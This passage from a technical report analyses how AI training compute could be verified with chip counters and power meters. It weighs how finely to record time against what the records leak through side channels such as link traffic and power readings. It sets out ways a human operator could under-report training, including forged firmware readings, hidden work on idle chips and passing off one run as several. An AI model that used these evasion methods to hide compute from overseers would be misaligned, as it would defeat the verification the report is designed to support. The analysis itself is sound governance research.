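| 12% | at least 77% | at least 75% | 0.6–1.6% |

The middle column is the realistic one for a large run. Even with the better model, the operator of the reference run could leave out between 7 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the upper end of which is almost twice the EU's threshold.

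Conditions in the building can add another error shared by all the chips. Tran and colleagues found that water-cooled V100s used 12% less energy than air-cooled ones on the same programs. A verifier who calibrated the model on air-cooled chips would therefore overestimate the energy use of every chip in a water-cooled data centre. If arithmetic accounted for 40% of the energy, an operator there could leave 30% of the operations unreported and the predicted energy would still match the measured energy. Weather has a smaller effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

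The best remedy is to calibrate the model by running known work on the operator's own chips under the same cooling. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that repeating the declared work on similar hardware would lower their worst-case figure for hidden work from 1.16 times the chip's full-speed capacity to 0.34. But the verifier would also have to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, because a different voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, the figure would stay near 1, and they say no way to confirm it is ready for use.

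### When two readings are independent

All these calculations assume that the energy reading is accurate. If the chip's firmware supplies both the energy total and the operation count, someone who can alter one can probably alter both. They could then report the operation count, energy and memory traffic of a slower job, and the false report would pass every check.

This is less of a problem for a cloud provider, whose tenants can't change the firmware. The provider can use the checks mainly to find broken counters and wrong conversion factors. A foreign verifier needs at least one reading that doesn't pass through the chip.

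Checking FLOP per joule requires a power meter, because some external sensors can't measure total energy. The coil that Kimpson used, for example, registers only changes in current, and Kimpson had no voltage measurement to go with it.

A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also record the energy used by processors, switches and cooling. The verifier would have to estimate and subtract that energy, and any error would affect the result for all the chips. Measuring each chip avoids the subtraction but may require redesigning the server to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply. In either case, Baker and colleagues recommend inspections for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

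In the reference run, a network tap would record a million exchanges of gradients, so the operator couldn't claim fewer steps. It would also record pipeline traffic, which grows with the number of tokens in each step.

Even readings from separate devices can lead to the same wrong estimate if the verifier converts them using the same assumption. If the operator declares 16-bit training but uses an 8-bit format, estimates from active cycles and from an external power meter could both be half the true figure, so comparing them would not reveal the error. A separate cycle counter for each format would reveal it, but the verifier would have to trust the chip to report the counts correctly.

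### Plausible reports

One objection is that consistent readings show only that a report is plausible. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a power measurement may fit a "menu of options", each with a different number of operations. An operator could claim the smallest number for every server. Baker and colleagues suggest rejecting combinations of claims that would make little sense for an operator trying to use its hardware efficiently.

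An operator can lie plausibly only by wasting computation or leaving chips idle, as long as one of the readings is outside the operator's control. If the operator claims a utilisation of 20%, the declared program must also be that slow when the verifier repeats part of it. An operator who slows the program down to match runs it at half the speed of the reference run. Using the idle time for hidden training would raise the power draw, and the external meter would record the increase.

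This burden may be too small to deter a determined operator. In one test by Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 whose declared work took up about a fifth of its capacity did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity without using a suspicious amount of energy. That declared utilisation would not look unusually low, since the NVIDIA jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged 25%.

An agreement could make such lies harder by setting a minimum efficiency and treating any shortfall as undeclared work. With a minimum of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the operator of the reference run could leave out at most 30% of its operations. But an honest developer whose efficiency fell by a third from the same starting point, as in Fernandez and colleagues' largest job, would reach only 3.8 × 10^11 and would have to improve its software or explain its extra energy use.

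## How finely to record time, and what the record reveals

Two operators can report the same totals for operations, energy and traffic after doing different work. To tell these workloads apart, a chip can record how much each counter rose during each day, hour or second. These time bins make it easier to recognise training and find the chips that took part in a run. But shorter bins reveal more about the developer's model, both to the verifier and to anyone who steals the record.

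### What a total leaves out

A single total doesn't show when the chips did the work. The reference run passes the EU's threshold on its 19th day, but a total read at the end wouldn't show that. If an agreement required a two-week pause in training, a total couldn't confirm that the operator had observed it. Daily bins would be enough to date the crossing and check the pause.

A total also can't show how many runs there were. Ten models trained one after another for a week each, with 3.84 × 10^24 FLOP per model, would produce the same total as the reference run, but each would be below the EU's threshold. Bins show a break between runs only if the chips stop for long enough. A ten-minute stop lowers an hourly bin by 17% and a daily one by 0.7%. But a crash looks much the same as a change of model, so an operator could pass off one run as ten by claiming that its crashes were changes of model.

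Only short bins show whether chips worked in step. In the reference run, all the copies of the model average their gradients every six seconds. Suppose instead that half the chips trained one model with steps of 6.0 seconds, and the other half trained another with steps of 6.1 seconds. They would drift apart by a whole step every 366 seconds, so about six minutes of one-second bins would be enough to tell the two groups apart. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a verifier needs to know which chips belonged to a run because an operator could otherwise report only some of them.

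### Six-second steps in long and short bins

The table shows how much data one counter would produce over the reference run, at eight bytes per value.

| Time bin | Values per chip | Values from all chips | Data | Steps per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 1 | 16,000 | 0.13 MB | 1 million |
| Day | 70 | 1.1 million | 9 MB | 14,400 |
| Hour | 1,667 | 27 million | 213 MB | 600 |
| Minute | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 13 GB | 10 |
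| Second | 6 million | 96 billion | 770 GB | 1/6 |
| Tenth of a second | 60 million | 960 billion | 7.7 TB | 1/60 |

A company with 16,000 AI chips can easily store even 7.7 TB, and reading the counters every second adds little overhead, so privacy is the main reason to prefer long bins.

Suppose that in every step the matrix units work at 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s for four seconds, then wait two seconds for other chips. In units of 10^14 FLOP, one-second bins record 6, 6, 6, 6, 0, 0 and then repeat. Three-second bins record 18 and 6 if they start with the step, but 12 and 12 if they start two seconds later, so the pattern disappears. Hourly bins always record 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

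Ten-second bins can be misleading. They read 48, 36, 36, repeating every 30 seconds, although nothing in the run takes 30 seconds. A verifier who knew about this effect could list six seconds as one possible step length but couldn't be sure of it.

To measure a rhythm reliably, the bins must be shorter than half its period. Averaging also flattens it. If a smooth rhythm has period T, bins of length w preserve this share of its height:

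share preserved = |sin(πw ÷ T)| ÷ (πw ÷ T)

For six-second steps, the share is 95% with one-second bins, 83% with two-second bins, 17% with ten-second bins and less than 0.1% with hourly bins. A run with one-second steps would need bins shorter than half a second. The chips' clocks also have to agree to within a fraction of a bin, or chips that work in step will appear out of step.

Hourly bins can still help match chips to a run, because a fault in one machine usually stops all the others in the run. If the reference run had two faults a day, as ByteDance's training jobs did, its chips would share about 140 stops. Two unrelated runs would rarely keep stopping at the same times for weeks. This evidence takes much longer to collect than six minutes of one-second bins, and a power failure could stop unrelated runs together, but hourly bins don't reveal how long a step takes.

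### What each counter would give away

With one-second bins, an operation counter would show that the chips in the reference run perform 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP per step. A competitor could divide this by six to get 6.4 × 10^18, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step, but would not learn either number separately.

A link counter could help separate them. Each chip sends 12.4 GB of gradients per step, which suggests 3.1 billion parameters per chip if each gradient takes up two bytes. A competitor who also knew that 128 chips shared a copy of the model could combine the two counters to work out that the model had 400 billion parameters and the batch had 16 million tokens.

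| Counter | Hourly bins | One-second bins also show |
|---|---|---|
| Operations or active cycles | utilisation and long stops | step length, parameters × batch size |
| Memory traffic | average arithmetic intensity | parts of the step that rely heavily on memory |
| Traffic between chips | average load on the links | size and timing of large exchanges |
| Memory occupancy | memory the run needs | how the memory filled up at the start |
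| Power | energy use and long stops | step length, roughly |

Over a whole run, short bins would also show when the developer changed the batch size, paused to test the model or lost work in a crash. Some of this is useful to a competitor who doesn't know the model's design, because it shows which settings the developer tried and how reliably its data centre works.

### Attacks through shared hardware

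Security researchers have extracted similar information from real chips. They usually act as an attacker who shares a machine with the victim and observes a side channel, which is a physical or timing effect that accidentally leaks information.

Early attacks recovered the structure of small networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes *Leaky DNN*, a 2020 attack on GPUs shared by several users. The attacker measured delays that arose when the chip switched between users' programs, and from these inferred the types and order of a neural network's layers. *DeepSniffer*, from the same year, inferred architectures from hints such as the volume of memory reads and writes.

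One-second bins are too long to show individual layers. If each copy of the reference model processed its share of the batch in 32 pieces, a forward pass through one layer would take a chip at most about 8 milliseconds, so every bin would average over dozens of passes. Reading counters for each kernel gives far more detail but makes programs much slower. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a 2026 system called WAVE used 24 such counters to identify families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy, but the profiler made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

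Link traffic can identify a program without showing its layers. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) continuously monitored NVLink on machines with P100 and V100 chips while another user ran one of 18 programs: ten neural networks in training and eight molecular simulations. The best classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false identifications, was 98% when the program ran on two GPUs and 85 to 91% when it ran on eight.

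The attack used NVIDIA's link counters, some of which include other users' traffic, and the delays that the victim's transfers caused. Switching off the counters would have helped only partly, because the delays alone still gave an F1 score of 97% for two GPUs on Google's cloud and 73 to 82% for eight. In another test on Google's cloud, Zhang and colleagues identified which of 50 animated characters a customer was rendering in a separate virtual machine, with an F1 score above 88%. They suggest restricting access to the counters and making the clock coarser.

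Power and temperature readings revealed more about a model's design. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took seven readings a second for two minutes from an A40, a data-centre GPU, while it ran inference. Across eight published language models from four families, their classifier named the right family 89% of the time on average. Within two of the families, it identified the number of attention heads or layers every time. Its average accuracy for families was still about 89% when other work was running on the same chip.

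When a cloud company divides a GPU among several customers, the power and temperature sensors still measure the whole chip, so one customer's readings depend on what the others are doing. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable these readings for security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and divided chips. A meter that sent its readings only to the verifier would prevent customers from using them to learn about each other's work, but it would still leak that information to the verifier.

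Longer bins might not have prevented the attack. The models differed in how much power they drew and how fast they heated the chip, and averaging over a minute would preserve much of that difference. A sensor outside the chip has the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and a verifier's current coil would pick up the same field.

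None of these results shows that a meter would leak a model's weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think. In the reference run, a one-second bin combines about 4 × 10^14 operations on each chip, so it would be impossible to pick out the effect of any single weight.

### The MIT Supercloud challenge

Researchers who run shared computers have also tried to identify models from monitoring data, but for other purposes. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) lists saving energy, improving job scheduling and identifying policy violations among the aims of a public "Datacenter Challenge". The challenge's dataset came from the MIT Supercloud, an academic cluster.

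In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 training jobs on V100s for the part of the challenge on classifying work. The jobs used 26 network designs from ten families, including image classifiers, language models and networks for molecules. Each example contained about 60 seconds of data from one GPU, with nine readings a second from seven sensors. The sensors measured GPU and memory utilisation, free and used memory, two temperatures and power.

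A random forest identified the right design out of 26 in 93.0% of test examples taken from the middle of a job. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Accuracy was lower for the first minute of a job, at 82 to 83% for the best versions, probably because all jobs begin by loading and preparing data.

For their best classifier, Tang and colleagues reduced the 3,780 readings in each example to 28 numbers, which measured how much each sensor's readings varied and how each pair of sensors' readings varied together. These numbers do not depend on the order of the readings. Neural networks that did use the order performed slightly worse on the same minute. A record can therefore identify a model even if someone has shuffled the timestamps, as long as the individual readings remain. Averaging over the whole minute would remove the variation within it, but not the differences in memory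 use or average power.

These accuracies may be somewhat overstated. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, each with its own recordings, so the classifier may have been trained on recordings from one GPU and tested on those from another in the same job. It also chose from a list of known designs. A competitor would be more interested in a design not on any list, although recognising that a secret model closely resembles a published one could also be useful.

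| Study | Readings | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | link traffic and delays, continuously | which of 18 programs another user ran |
| Tang and colleagues | seven sensors, 9 times a second for a minute | which of 26 network designs was in training |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | power and temperature, 7 times a second for two minutes | model family, number of attention heads or layers |

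Rahman and Tajdari call their one-second readings "privacy-preserving" because the readings give no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. The term is fair as far as direct access goes, but a developer could reasonably object to it, because Tang and colleagues used several of the same sensors to identify designs. They took nine readings a second, and nobody has tested whether one a second would have worked as well.

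Readings every ten seconds also reveal a lot about a machine's users. Cankur's *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* used such readings from the Perlmutter supercomputer to see how evenly jobs loaded their GPUs. About half of the most uneven jobs left three-quarters of their GPUs underused, mostly because users had reserved four and used one. A company might not want its competitors or investors to know how much of its hardware is underused.

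### Evidence from household electricity meters

Privacy researchers have studied the effect of time bins most thoroughly in smart electricity meters. A household's power draw jumps when someone switches on a kettle or an oven, and software can recognise appliances from these jumps. Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that detection declines once the interval between readings is longer than half the time an appliance stays on. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) calls the decline dramatic.

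A training step is a little like a kettle switched on every six seconds. For the example step, with four seconds of arithmetic and two of waiting, Eibl and Engel's rule gives a limit of two seconds, close to the three seconds that follow from the step's length. The comparison is inexact. A training run repeats its step a million times, while a household may use its oven once a day, and this repetition lets an analyst find a much weaker pattern.

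Long time bins hide individual events better than they hide size. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) took a year of electricity readings from 1,208 Austrian households and tried to predict eight characteristics, such as home ownership, from a single week's use. The bins ranged from 15 minutes to seven days, so the longest reduced a week's record to one number.

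Accuracy fell as the bins became longer, but it hardly changed between 15 minutes and one hour, or between one day and seven. The classifiers could infer the size of a home even from coarse data, but they needed short bins to detect the use of a swimming pool. Similarly, any meter reveals the size of a training run, which is usually what the verifier wants to know, while sufficiently long bins hide the step length.

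The plateaus also suggest that making bins slightly longer may hide nothing more. For the reference run, two-second bins would record half as much data as one-second bins but still show every step. Moving from one-minute to one-hour bins would do little more to hide the steps, because one-minute bins already average them out, but it would blur short stops.

What the record reveals also depends on how many devices share a meter. *Enhancing User Privacy by Preprocessing*, which tested rounding, averaging and less frequent readings, points out that software recognises appliances much better when fewer of them are connected. A meter on every chip, like a meter on every wall socket, would record each device separately. One meter for the whole building would hide small jobs among the others, but it would not hide the reference run, because that run's 16,000 chips all pause together.

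### Coarser bins, rounding and noise

A developer's simplest protection is to use longer bins. Hourly bins would hide the six-second steps but still show when the work took place. They would also limit how much data a spy could smuggle out by varying the load on the chips. At one bit per chip per bin, a spy could use the 16,000 chips to send out 12 GB over the whole run with one-second bins, but only 3 MB with hourly ones. For comparison, the model's weights are 800 GB.

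With longer recording intervals, the verifier can no longer recognise training by its rhythm or quickly find out which chips work in step. *Holistic Privacy for Electricity, Water, and Natural Gas Metering* (2020) likewise objects that longer intervals protect household privacy but defeat the purpose of a smart meter, so they are not an acceptable solution alone. Longer intervals do not defeat the main purpose of a compute meter, because a single total is enough for that.

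Rounding hides exact amounts but not timing. If the meter rounded each one-second bin in the earlier example to the nearest 10^15 FLOP, the readings would become 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 in units of 10^14 FLOP, and the step would be as obvious as before. Adding up the rounded values would put the reference run at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.84 × 10^25. To avoid this error, the meter would have to carry the remainder into the next bin or report an exact total separately.

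Adding random noise to each reading has the opposite effect, because the errors largely cancel when the readings are summed. *DREAM* (2012) proposes household meters that add noise to every reading and encrypt the result before sending it. If an AI chip added noise as large as the signal (about 6 × 10^14 FLOP) to every one-second bin, the total for the reference run would typically be off by only 0.0005%.

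Noise works well for households because each home's secret appears only in its own readings, whereas all the chips in a training run reveal the same steps. Averaging the readings of 16,000 chips would cancel most of the noise and make the steps visible again. Noise strong enough to hide the steps even after averaging would also hide them from the verifier. Even moderate noise makes it harder to compare one chip's counters with one another. The noise would also have to come from the meter itself, because an operator might try to hide false readings in it.

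Nobody has measured this trade-off for AI chips as researchers have for electricity. *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in the Smart Grid* (2014) examined how well a scheme for controlling household appliances worked as it received fewer readings. The equivalent experiment for chips would run a training detector on readings taken at intervals from one second to one hour and test what an attacker could infer from each record. Rahman and Tajdari varied how long a stretch of readings their classifier used, but took a reading every second throughout and left other rates to later work.

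### Random audit windows

The verifier could receive hourly bins most of the time and one-second bins for short periods chosen at random. *Privacy and Customer Segmentation in the Smart Grid* (2014) mentions varying the sampling rate as a possible protection for households, though it predicts that any reduction in data would make the meter less useful.

With one five-minute window per day, the verifier would see about 0.35% of the one-second record. If an operator used a chip for hidden training 5% of the time, at unpredictable moments, 69 daily windows would have a 97% chance of overlapping with it at least once. With many chips and a different window for each, the verifier would probably catch the hidden training on the first day. The operator must not know when a window is about to open, so the chip has to record every second and discard most of the data afterwards.

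Windows protect the history of a run better than the design of the model. A competitor would miss most crashes and changes of settings, but five minutes contain 50 steps of the reference run, enough to measure the length of a step precisely. Tang and colleagues needed only one minute to identify a design, and Chaudhuri and colleagues needed two.

The verifier also has to decide whether all chips should use the same windows. Separate windows give more chances to catch hidden training. Shared windows are better for identifying which chips work in step, but an operator could avoid them all if it learned the schedule.

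### Keeping the detailed record on the chip

A more ambitious remedy is to analyse the detailed record on the chip and release only the result. The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could report facts about timing as well as totals, such as that no chip trained a model in a given week, or that one group of chips never worked in sync with another.

Ten counters with one-second bins would fill 480 MB per chip over the reference run, so memory would not be a problem. The chip could also keep only a summary, such as Tang and colleagues' 28 numbers for each minute, and delete the readings. The guarantee processors would have to exchange some data to establish which chips worked in step, and they could encrypt and sign that data.

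The verifier can't re-examine readings that no longer exist, even if someone invents a better detector a year later. The verifier also depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. An operator wrongly judged to be training can hardly contest the verdict without revealing the record, and a false verdict of "no training" may never be discovered.

A public design makes this harder. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design published so that rival states can trust it, but the operator could then test disguises in private on a copy of the classifier. When Rahman and Tajdari assumed an attacker who knew the classifier's inner workings, up to 94% of the disguised training escaped detection before they retrained the classifier on the new disguises. Regular updates would help, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could require one about every three months. But an update would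 not correct earlier misclassifications.

A compromise would be to treat the detailed record the way Cankaya and colleagues' gateway treats network traffic. The verifier would receive only a daily hash of the record, and the operator would disclose a few hours of it if a dispute arose. The operator would have to keep the record, and the agreement would have to treat a missing record as a violation, or at least as grounds for an inspection.

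### When the verifier needs the detail

Developers' concerns go beyond trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use monitoring hardware to expand surveillance and suppress legitimate work, and they want rules on who may see the data and how they may use it. Petrie and colleagues fear that transparency between rival states could worsen an arms race. A daily record of how a rival trains its models could contribute to that, even if no single reading was worth much.

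The verifier has an equally legitimate interest in detailed records. Without them, it has to take the operator's word for which chips worked together and which were serving customers.

A cloud provider can already read most of these counters every second, so the tenant's protection has to come mainly from rules about how the provider uses the readings. The provider could calculate daily totals automatically, delete the more detailed readings, and keep the readings away from its own AI developers. A foreign verifier doesn't already have this access, and it can permanently keep whatever it receives. Longer time bins and verdicts from the chip are therefore more valuable with a foreign verifier, but the verdicts require hardware that doesn't yet exist.

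How much detail the verifier needs also depends on the rule. Short bins are necessary only when a company wants the verifier to leave some of its work out of the count. Suppose a company's chips can perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and an agreement allows it 10^26 FLOP of training. The company could stop at 10^26 FLOP in total and disclose nothing more. Alternatively, it could use the full capacity and release a finer record, or a verdict based on one, to show that at least half the work was for customers. The company would decide whether the extra computation was worth the loss of secrecy.
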